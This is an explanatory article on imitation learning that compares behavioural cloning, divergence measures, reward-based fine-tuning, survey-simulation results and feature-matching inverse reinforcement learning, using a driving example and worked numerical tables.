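# Which features of a human demonstrator an imitation-learning policy must reproduce

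## What does it mean for a policy to match a demonstrator?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of someone who already has it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, most adults can drive a car, but almost none can write down the rules they follow. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) counts ALVINN among the field's earliest successes. ALVINN was a small neural network from Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the late 1980s to turn images into driving actions.

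A car records a driver's trips. She stops at red lights, keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, hums, and drifts slightly to the left in her lane. A state is the situation she faces at a given moment: her speed, her place in the lane, the gap in front, and the colour of the light. An action is what she does in that state, such as pressing the brake. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a whole trip, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory that serves as an example. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The driver has a policy in this sense, since she brakes at some yellow lights and drives through others, and the learner has to acquire one.

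A reward is a number that scores how well things go, such as a point for each kilometre driven and a large penalty for a collision. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward. An imitation learner often has no reward to learn from. Osa and colleagues give the example of driving, where a person can easily show good behaviour but would struggle to define the reward for it.

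The simplest imitation-learning method is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to assign higher probability to the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. The demonstrator need not be a person. *LM-GRASP* (2026) uses behavioural cloning to order jobs in a schedule, and its demonstrations come from a search algorithm.

The policy should presumably pick up two of the driver's four habits, the stops and the safe distance. The hum is harmless and the drift is a fault, but the recording doesn't label them that way, so a request for a policy "like the driver" doesn't yet specify which habits to copy. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things share some property and no two share all of them, so "similar" tells us nothing until somebody states in what respect. Once somebody has, he added, the word "similar" adds nothing.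 One of his examples is the order "Do that again", which might mean swatting another fly or repeating the same movement.

### Four demands, from strongest to weakest

Definitions of imitation learning don't specify how closely a policy must match the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) observe in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that some tasks require the expert's precise trajectory, while others allow a different path to a similar result. It helps to separate four things one might ask of a policy.

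The strictest standard is that the policy has the same inner process as the driver. It would brake at a red light because something inside it works the way her perception and judgement work. Recordings of behaviour cannot show whether a policy meets this standard, because two different mechanisms can produce the same action probabilities in every situation. A policy that did share the driver's inner process would also behave as she does, given the same senses and controls.

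A policy has global behavioural identity with the driver if it matches her action probabilities in every possible situation, including a flooded underpass she has never met, whatever mechanism produces them. Osa and colleagues point out that demonstrations covering all situations usually cost too much to collect, so the learner will run into states that the recordings lack. There is a fact about what the driver would do in those states, but the data do not contain it. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a powerful system has to match a human this closely.

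A more modest demand is that the policy match the demonstrator's action probabilities in the demonstrated situations, which is roughly what behavioural cloning pursues. This covers the hum and the drift as well as the braking, if the recording includes them. The demand is harder to meet than it looks, because a recording shows the action taken but not the probabilities behind it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast this with knowledge distillation, in which one neural network trains on the full output of another. At a crossroads, the distilled network would receive "80 per cent right, 20 per cent left", while the imitation learner receives only "right". If the state includes a camera image, no situation ever occurs twice. The learner can then estimate a probability only by treating nearby situations as alike, which again raises Goodman's question of in what respect they are alike.

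The weakest of the four demands is that the policy match the demonstrator's values on chosen features. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, an action or a whole course of behaviour, such as the gap to the car ahead or the number of red lights run. Suppose the driver keeps an average gap of 30 metres and runs no red lights. A policy that reproduces those two figures meets the demand, even if it is silent and keeps to the middle of the lane. It may also reach the average in a way she never would, by following at 10 metres half the time and at 50 metres the other half. A method that matches only chosen features therefore guarantees similarity only in those features.

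A policy that exactly matched the driver's action probabilities in every situation the driver can get into would also match the driver's feature values. If the policy matches those probabilities only approximately, on a finite sample of situations, its feature values might not match, because a small steering error can take the car to a part of the road that no recording covers.

### Four choices that every method makes

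Osa and colleagues write the common aim of many imitation methods as one formula:

π* = arg min D(q(φ), p(φ))

Here φ stands for the features, q for their distribution when the expert acts, p for their distribution when the learner acts, and D for a measure of how far apart q and p are. The learner looks for the policy π* that minimizes D. Specifying the symbols involves four choices.

How closely a policy can match a demonstrator depends partly on what the learner observes. For example, a car without a microphone cannot detect a driver's humming. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish demonstrations that include the expert's actions from observations that show only how the situation changed, from which the learner must infer what the expert did. Missing information can also teach the learner unnecessary behaviour. Osa and colleagues describe a person who steers round an obstacle that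 the robot's sensors do not register. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it after the obstacle is gone.

Another question is which features count. Osa and colleagues list "What should we imitate?" among the basic questions for anyone building an imitation-learning system, because recordings contain redundant information and movements that the learner should not copy. The designer does not have to pick features by hand. φ can be as general as the raw pixels of an image, in which case everything visible in them is a candidate for copying, including the drift.

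Whether a policy matches a demonstrator also depends on how much weight each feature gets. If a method leaves the weights unstated and adds up errors over everything it has recorded, whatever occurs most often dominates the sum, so the features are not weighted equally in any useful sense.

The last choice is which situations to measure the match over. Behavioural cloning averages over the situations in the recordings. A method could instead average over the situations the policy itself gets into, which differ from the recorded ones as soon as the policy makes mistakes.

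### Measuring how far apart two policies are

A policy consists of probabilities, so comparing two policies means comparing probability distributions. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For example, the driver might brake at a yellow light 80 per cent of the time and drive on the other 20 per cent. Her probability of action a is d(a), and the policy's is π(a).

Total variation is half the sum of |d(a) − π(a)| over all actions. If the policy brakes with probability 0.6 and drives on with probability 0.4, the total variation is 0.2. The probability of any event therefore differs by at most 0.2 between d and π.

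The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the driver's action distribution d and the policy's action distribution π depends on their order. Forward KL, from driver to policy, is the sum over actions a of d(a) × ln(d(a)/π(a)), which averages the log ratio over the driver's actions. Reverse KL, from policy to driver, is the sum of π(a) × ln(π(a)/d(a)), which averages over the policy's actions.

Log loss requires only the recorded action, because it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to that action. The 60/40 policy has a loss of 0.51 when the driver brakes and 0.92 when she drives on.

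The table compares four policies at the yellow light, using natural logarithms.

| Policy | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes 80%, drives on 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Brakes 60%, drives on 40% | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.592 |
| Always brakes | 0.20 | infinite | 0.223 | infinite |
| Brakes 79%, drives on 20%, swerves into oncoming traffic 1% | 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.510 |

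Always braking and the 60/40 policy are equally far from the driver in total variation. But forward KL is infinite for always braking, because the driver sometimes does something that this policy never does. The driver never swerves, so reverse KL is infinite for the swerving policy, while its forward KL is only 0.010, even though the swerving would eventually kill someone. Forward KL penalizes omissions heavily and rare additions lightly, and reverse KL does the opposite.

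Osa and colleagues show the same difference when a simple distribution is fitted to one with two peaks. The closest fit under forward KL averages over both peaks, while the closest fit under reverse KL concentrates on one. Forward KL is more practical because it averages over the driver's actions, which a recording supplies. Reverse KL requires the learner to generate its own actions and determine how likely the driver would have been to take them.

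In the last column, the average log loss is always 0.500 plus the forward KL. The 0.500 is the driver's unpredictability (her entropy), which no policy can reduce, so minimising log loss and minimising forward KL lead to the same policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence for language models. Because of this equivalence, a learner that sees only single actions can still aim to match the probabilities behind them.

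Log loss has this property because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score. Some plausible scores are not proper. One example is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. If a driver brakes 80% of the time, a policy that brakes with probability p scores 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1, so training on this score would produce a policy that always brakes.

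A proper scoring rule still does not weight actions by how much they matter. Suppose the car records ten times a second whether the driver is humming, which gives 36,000 samples in an hour. She hums half the time and stops at all 20 red lights. A policy that predicts the hum separately at each sample, and stops at every light but hums 40 per cent of the time, has a total log loss about 735 higher than a perfect copy's. If the policy instead hums exactly as she does but has a 50 per cent chance of running each red light, the excess is only about 14, so the policy that runs red lights scores as much the better imitation.

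### Where imitation is in use

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way to train machine-learning systems, although few researchers described their work that way. Object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. In the vocabulary above, the picture is the state, the label is the action, and the trajectory is one step long. Christiano's main exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, though he noted that some then-recent work on Go copied expert players.

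Language models have since made his point much easier to accept. Zeng and colleagues describe the usual stages of training. Pre-training minimises log loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word) over the training text, which was more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss to prompts paired with an expert's answers. They present this as closely related to behavioural cloning, with the prompt plus the answer so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers then commonly train a reward model on human judgements of which answer is better, and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives to the language model's answers.

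The expert in fine-tuning is often another model. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a warm-up before reinforcement learning for research agents, which search for sources and work through multi-step questions. Since human demonstrations are slow and costly to gather, developers often have a stronger model, such as GPT-5, produce the demonstrations instead. In robotics, *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations collected across different robots among the sources of experience for today's systems, including systems that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

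*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the common view that a fine-tuned model learns the form of a task but not why the expert's path was good, and can at best match its demonstrator. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that fine-tuning can't convey why the path was good. They prove that the fine-tuning objective is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, so a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for each token. They extracted that reward, used it for further reinforcement learning, and got better results than the fine-tuned models on tests of instruction-following. However, the reward comes from the same demonstrations, so it can't be used to check independently whether the demonstrator was right.

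In fine-tuning, too, a default can replace a deliberate choice about what to match. *RASFT* (2026) points out that the standard loss applies uniformly to every token of an expert's worked solution, even though that solution is only one of the possible routes to the answer.

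## Must a policy reproduce the demonstrator's whole range of actions?

An expert's worked solution is usually one of many that would earn full marks. Fine-tuning with log loss trains a policy to match the expert's mix of solutions. But a developer may only want a policy that succeeds as often as the expert does, whatever mix of solutions it uses.

These two aims can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose a question has three correct answers, A, B and C, and the demonstrator gives them 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. One policy always answers B. Another answers A 65 per cent, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent of the time, and answers wrongly the remaining 5 per cent.

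| Policy | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.80 | infinite | 1.61 | 100% |
| A 65%, B 20%, C 10%, wrong 5% | 0.05 | 0.052 | infinite | 95% |

The second policy is a much better copy by total variation and forward KL, yet it is the only one that makes mistakes. Reverse KL happens to rank the policies as accuracy does here, but computing it requires more than a recording.

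A policy that closely copies the demonstrator will be nearly as accurate. Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two, and answering correctly is an event, so a policy within 0.05 of a perfect demonstrator is at least 95 per cent accurate. But a policy can match the demonstrator's accuracy without being a close copy. The policy that always answers B does so at a total variation distance of 0.8.

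### Modelling the demonstrator or modelling correctness

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that supervised fine-tuning should aim for accuracy, or reward more generally, rather than try to match the demonstrator's distribution. An International Mathematical Olympiad problem has an enormous number of full-mark solutions, which differ in approach, wording and even spacing, but a contestant needs only one.

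They model the task as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. The question is the situation and the whole answer is the action. Treating a long proof as a single action sets aside the way errors can build up over a long task. An unknown reward function r*(x, y) scores answer y to question x between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The learner receives m questions, each with one answer from the demonstrator, and never sees a reward. The value V(π) of a policy π is its expected reward on a new question, which is just its accuracy when rewards are 0 or 1. If π̂ is the learned policy and π̃ the demonstrator's, the goal is

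V(π̂) ≥ V(π̃) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. The demonstrator's probabilities do not appear in this goal except through their value.

To generalise to new questions, a learner must assume something about what it is trying to learn. It can assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class Π and allow any reward function, or assume that the reward function belongs to a known class R and allow any demonstrator. For mathematics, the first option requires a model of how particular students write solutions, while the second requires only a model of what makes a solution correct. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical to assume that the demonstrator's policy lies in the learner's class, though much of imitation learning theory makes this assumption.

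Either class can be huge, because the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of its size. For example, a neural network with N 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(32N) functions, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 32N.

Joshi and colleagues show that when the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that they always give a best possible answer, assuming a small class of reward functions is weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Suppose a developer has a small class of policies that includes the demonstrator's. The developer can turn each policy into an artificial reward function that gives 1 to every answer the policy ever produces and 0 to all others, so there are no more reward functions than policies. A learner that does well on the demonstrator's artificial reward also does well on the true one, because all the demonstrator's answers are best answers.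 Any method that works for small reward classes therefore works for small policy classes too.

The conversion fails in the other direction, because a reward class of size one can correspond to infinitely many possible demonstrators. If the only reward in the class accepts answers A, B and C, every way of dividing probability among the three gives an optimal policy, and the division can change from one question to the next. The argument also depends on the demonstrator being optimal. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the artificial reward accepts the errors too.

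### How maximum likelihood can fail

Maximum likelihood selects the policy that gives the recorded answers the highest probability, or equivalently minimises log loss on them. It learns by copying the demonstrator's distribution, and this works well when the demonstrator is optimal and belongs to a small class Π. Joshi and colleagues, building on earlier work by Dylan Foster and others, show that the learned policy then falls short of the demonstrator by at most 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m.

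Maximum likelihood may fail when only the reward class is small. Their simplest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate reward functions. The true one accepts only 0, so the demonstrator always answers 0. The other accepts both answers. Suppose a policy answers 0 to every question in the training set and 1 to every other question. It gives each recorded answer probability 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood, but it is wrong on every new question. The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood. The example shows that log loss cannot rule out a useless policy, but it doesn't show that training would find one.

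A second construction removes the ties. The learner now considers one policy per reward function, which spreads its probability evenly over all the answers that function accepts. On the only question, the true reward function accepts 21 answers and a rival accepts 20. They share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The rival's policy gives this answer probability 1/20 and the true function's policy gives it 1/21, so maximum likelihood picks the rival's policy however many demonstrations there are. That policy is right 5 per cent of the time. The failure depends on an awkward choice of policies, since a policy free to repeat the demonstrator's answer would have been perfect.

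Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, give an example in which maximum likelihood does not select the demonstrator's policy, even though it is among the candidates. For every question, answers 1 and 2 are correct and answer 3 is wrong. The demonstrator gives each correct answer with probability 1/2. Each of the other candidates gives one correct answer with probability 5/8, the other with probability 1/8, and the wrong answer with probability 1/4, and which correct answer is more likely can vary by question. If no question occurs twice in the training set, one of these candidates assigns probability 5/8 to every recorded answer. Its average log loss is 0.47, against 0.69 for the demonstrator's policy, so maximum likelihood selects it even though it answers wrongly a quarter of the time.

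This is consistent with log loss being a proper scoring rule, because properness concerns the expected score, and these candidates are varied enough for one of them to fit any particular sample by luck. On new questions the lucky policy would have an average log loss of about 1.27, so a test on held-out demonstrations would expose it. These examples are all worst cases constructed for a proof. They show that a low log loss on the training set doesn't guarantee accuracy, but not how often large models fail in this way.

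### A learner that never copies the demonstrator

A candidate reward function works like a marking scheme, and the alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every scheme in R. All weights start at 1. When the demonstrator is always correct, the learner does the following for each question:

1. For every possible answer, it adds up the weights of the schemes that accept that answer, and it gives the answer with the highest total.
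2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every scheme that rejects this answer to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every scheme that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's own.

Suppose there are four schemes, each with a weight of 1. The first accepts A and B, the second only B, the third only A, and the fourth B and C. Answer B has a total weight of 3, A has 2 and C has 1, so the learner answers B. The demonstrator answers A. The second and fourth schemes drop to zero, the first stays at 1, and the third rises to 2. The learner still does not know whether B was correct. If B was wrong, the third scheme must be the true one, and it now has more influence on the next answer.

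The doubling limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Because the learner chooses the answer with the most weight, step 3 never adds more weight than step 2 removes, so the total never exceeds its starting value, |R|. The true scheme accepts everything the demonstrator does, so its weight never drops to zero, and that weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't be more than |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million schemes, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence of questions. A plain majority vote among the schemes not yet ruled out, without the doubling, can make almost half a million.

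To apply this to a fixed training set, the learner goes through the data once and stores the policy it had at each step. It then answers each new question with a randomly chosen stored policy. If the demonstrator is optimal, the shortfall in value is at most (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ. For a million schemes, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is just under four percentage points. It does not depend on the number of possible answers. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the learner lowers weights gradually instead of setting them to zero, and the number of demonstrations needed may grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the method resembles one that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007.

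The learner does not need to identify the true scheme, because its guarantee holds for every scheme in R that is consistent with the demonstrations, including the true one.

Joshi and colleagues also prove that a demonstrator can be impossible to copy even when every policy performs perfectly. Suppose every answer is correct, so that any policy scores 100 per cent without any data, and the demonstrator has picked 0 or 1 for each question, following no pattern. If there are 2m questions and m demonstrations, at least half the questions never appear in the training set. On these the learner can only guess, and its average total variation distance from the demonstrator is at least one half. The average distance across all questions is therefore at least one quarter, and this holds for every m, provided the pool of questions grows with m. Human demonstrators do follow patterns, so the result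 doesn't show that copying people is hopeless, but it suggests that a learner could use a great deal of data to learn choices of wording and spacing that don't affect whether an answer is correct.

The drawback is that a direct implementation stores a weight for every scheme in R, which for a neural network means up to 2^(32N) weights. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

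Dhanakshirur and colleagues offer a substitute that takes little compute. They add a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, proportional to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which pushes the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens. Training data with one worked solution per problem don't show how the model should divide its remaining probability between other correct solutions and wrong ones, and the penalty reduces the amount left over. They fine-tuned a small, older model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.1 to 58.2 per cent at the heaviest penalty they tried. On short Python tasks, it rose from 52.7 to 57.1 per cent at a moderate penalty but fell to 53.8 per cent at the heaviest. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 42.0 to 47.2 per cent on competition mathematics.

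They also trained on final answers alone, which removes the alternative routes to a solution, and the gains largely disappeared, which supports their explanation. Their theorem is weaker support, because it assumes that the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates and gives every wrong answer zero probability. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

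Training with an entropy penalty means choosing not to copy the demonstrator's spread of answers. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) treats fine-tuning as the design of a target distribution and interprets many existing variants as implicit choices of target. On this view, the demonstrator's own distribution is only one possible target.

### What copying the distribution protects against

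The case against copying assumes that the developer knows roughly what counts as success. Suppose the answer key in the first example is mistaken and B is wrong. The demonstrator's accuracy then drops to 80 per cent, while that of the policy that always answers B drops to zero. The imperfect copy, whose answer probabilities are 65, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, drops to 75 per cent, still within five points of the demonstrator.

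A policy within total variation distance 0.05 of the demonstrator loses at most 0.05 in expected reward under any reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that nobody has thought of. Joshi and colleagues' learner has a guarantee only for the reward functions in R. If a human expert also points out the gaps in their solutions, and no function in R takes account of this, the policy may fail to do the same without scoring lower on any of those functions. Copying the demonstrator's distribution is therefore more valuable when a developer has less trust in the available measures of success, provided there is enough data to copy it.

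Keeping several kinds of answer is also useful when a policy gets more than one try. Joshi and colleagues extend their learner to tasks where it gives k answers and succeeds if any is correct, as when a program can test each answer automatically. The learner picks its answers one at a time, choosing each to satisfy the marking schemes that reject all the earlier ones. With nine answers per question and a million schemes, it fails on at most 6 questions, compared with 19 when it gives a single answer. This result supports giving varied answers, but the variety reflects the learner's uncertainty about which scheme is true and need not match the demonstrator's proportions of 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

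### When the distribution is the goal

The proportions themselves matter when researchers use a language model to simulate a population. Suppose A, B and C are opinions held by 70, 20 and 10 per cent of people. None of them is the correct answer, and a researcher can't learn about the minority from a simulator that always gives the same one. Joshi and colleagues reply that on questions without a consensus, a model should give a fuller answer that expresses its uncertainty rather than try to match a population. That seems right for an assistant with one user, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how a thousand people would fill in a questionnaire.

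*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Each test gave the model a description of a group of people and a multiple-choice question, then compared its predicted distribution of answers with the real one. The score, based on total variation, is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction only as accurate as giving every option an equal share. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

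Their finding about instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, may hold for longer. They compared 13 pairs of models before and after tuning and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. On questions where people mostly agreed, the tuned versions scored up to 40 points higher. The advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and became a disadvantage at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means people split evenly over all the options. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in objectives, since pre-training minimises forward KL divergence, while reinforcement learning from human feedback, as usually practised, minimises a reverse KL divergence and so favours a single good answer.

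Part of the measured difference may come from how the researchers obtained the distributions. For raw models, they read off the probability of each option, but they asked tuned models to write down percentages because this gave better results. A model that writes "30 per cent would choose A" is also predicting a distribution, and it wouldn't necessarily choose A 30 per cent of the time if asked repeatedly.

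The choice of divergence also matters. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, a 2026 work on security surveys, language models' answers looked close to humans' answers under Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. Most of the same models were far off under chi-square distance.

Training a simulator to predict individual answers can distort its distribution of answers. A reward for exact matches is an improper scoring rule, like the score that favoured always braking at the yellow light, so it pushes the simulator towards the majority answer.

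Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, using a 4-billion-parameter model and about 169,000 answers to 174 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, party, religion and other characteristics, and the model answered as that person. One version received a reward for matching the respondent's actual answer. Another received the same reward plus a correction for each demographic group. For unordered options, the correction is the share of real people in the group who chose the answer minus the share of the model's responses for that group that gave it. For example, if 30 per cent of Republicans chose an option and the model picks it 45 per cent of the time when answering as Republicans, the correction for picking it is −0.15.

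Ma and colleagues tested these versions on new respondents and compared them with the untrained model, a model fine-tuned with forward KL to match the groups' answer shares, and a baseline that ignores the respondent and draws from the overall shares for each question. The last column of the table gives the correlation between real and simulated groups' deviations from the overall shares.

| Method | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Group correlation |
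|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shares, ignoring the respondent | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| Forward-KL fine-tuning | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Reward for accuracy | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| Reward for accuracy and group shares | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 |

With the reward for accuracy, the divergence was more than ten times that of the simple baseline. Adding the correction for group shares lowered it by about a third without reducing accuracy. The baseline had the lowest divergence, but it gives Republicans and Democrats identical probabilities and so misses every difference between them. A simulator can match the overall distribution of answers almost perfectly and still fail to represent any particular group, so a goal of matching the distribution must specify whose distribution to match.

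The evidence covers only one survey and one small model. The forward-KL model also differed from the two rewarded models in its prompt and starting point, which may account for some of its low group correlation. The correction reduced the divergence by only 15 per cent on 65 questions that the model had not seen in training. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) similarly reports that models fine-tuned on real survey shares performed fairly well on new countries but less well on new questions.

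## How does matching only chosen features work?

A developer can list the features that might matter and look for a policy that has the same average on each feature as the demonstrator. This option is useful when the developer doesn't want to copy the demonstrator's whole distribution of actions but doesn't trust a single measure of success either. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed what such a match guarantees in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In driving, for example, their method requires the developer to name what a good driver cares about, such as a safe distance or a reasonable speed, but not to specify how the driver trades one off against another.

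### From features to a guarantee

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward in state s is a weighted sum of k features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w·φ(s)

Each feature φᵢ(s) lies between 0 and 1. For example, one feature could be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The weights can be positive or negative, and their absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner isn't given the weights.

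Later steps count for less. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies the reward once for every step that has passed. With γ = 0.9, sounding the horn counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. A policy's feature expectation for the horn is the average of this discounted total over many trips, and μ(π) is the list of these averages for all k features. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of feature expectations:

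V(π) = w·μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The learner estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trip and averaging the totals.

The match will rarely be exact, but a near match is almost as good:

|V(π_E) − V(π)| = |w·(μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, and the last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The gap in reward is at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. Since the weight vector's length is at most 1, a policy whose feature expectations are within distance ε of the demonstrator's earns a reward within ε of the demonstrator's.

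The effect of omitting a feature depends on its weight in the true reward. Suppose a developer lists following distance and speed but forgets the horn. The learned policy matches the driver exactly on distance and speed, but its feature expectation for the horn is 0.5 higher than hers. If the horn has no weight in the true reward, the policy gets the same reward as she does. If its weight is −0.5, the policy gets 0.25 less. The learner calculates a distance of zero in both cases, so its result doesn't distinguish them. With the horn on the list, the distance would have been 0.5. If the true weights were 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, the weight vector would have a length of 0.62, and the bound would correctly allow for a loss of up to 0.31.

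Omitting a small part of the reward from the features has a limited effect on the total. If the features miss at most 0.01 of the reward at each step, and γ = 0.99, the omitted part can raise or lower each policy's total by at most 1 point. This can widen the gap between the policy and the driver by at most 2 points, on a scale where a perfect total is 100.

### Finding a policy that matches

The algorithm needs a simulator, or some other way to try policies out, and a reinforcement-learning method that can find the best policy for any given reward. It works as follows:

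1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, in a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Estimate the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

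In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* on Arbital, Christiano describes the weights in step 2 as a classifier that separates the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's attempts so far.

Suppose the two features are the shares of time spent in the right lane and in the middle lane. The driver spends 60 per cent of her time in the right lane, 30 per cent in the middle and 10 per cent in the left, so her feature expectations, rescaled to shares of time, are (0.6, 0.3). The first policy always stays in the left lane, at (0, 0). The weights that best separate her from it are (0.89, 0.45), with a margin of 0.67, and the best policy for those weights always drives in the right lane, at (1, 0). A mixture of these two policies can match her time in the right lane but not in the middle lane. The new weights are therefore (0, 1), with a margin of 0.3, and reinforcement learning produces a policy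 that always drives in the middle lane, at (0, 1). No weights can now score the driver above all three policies, so the algorithm stops.

The learner can then match her feature expectations exactly by choosing a policy at random at the start of each trip: left lane with probability 0.1, right lane with 0.6 and middle lane with 0.3. But unlike the driver, the learner never changes lanes during a trip. The algorithm also hasn't recovered her true reward, since its last set of weights rewarded only driving in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, not on recovering the true reward.

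A developer who dislikes the mixture can inspect its policies and pick one. Whatever the true reward weights are, at least one of the policies does as well as the driver to within ε, because a mixture's expected reward can't exceed that of its best policy.

The number of demonstrations that the guarantee requires depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. For a failure probability of δ, it is enough to have

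m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With 15 features, 95 per cent confidence and an error of 0.1 on the share-of-time scale, this comes to about 19,000 trips. Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in their experiments. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region and rewards in only a few regions. Feature matching came close to the expert's reward after a few demonstrations. A learner that repeated the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed many more demonstrations. The comparison favoured feature matching because the researchers had built the true reward from the same 64 features.

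They also tested the method in a highway simulator with 15 features, five for the car's lane or side of the road and ten for its distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a policy for each by inspection. The table gives some of the feature expectations for two styles, a "nice" one that avoids collisions and a "nasty" one that hits as many cars as possible.

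| | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: demonstrator | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.598 |
| Nice: learned policy | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.604 |
| Nasty: demonstrator | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| Nasty: learned policy | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 |

The nasty policy collided slightly more often than its teacher. Its lane shares differed more from the teacher's, by up to 0.15, but its driving style was recognisably the same.

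### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, as the lane example shows, and many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If all the weights are zero, every policy is optimal, so that reward is consistent with anything the driver does. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which policies are optimal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that other differences between rewards do change the best policy, but may do so only in states that the demonstrations never reach. If the driver has never driven on ice, for example, we can't tell from her recordings how much weight skidding should have.

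*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, of all those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. This distribution makes some paths more likely than others only as far as matching those expectations requires.

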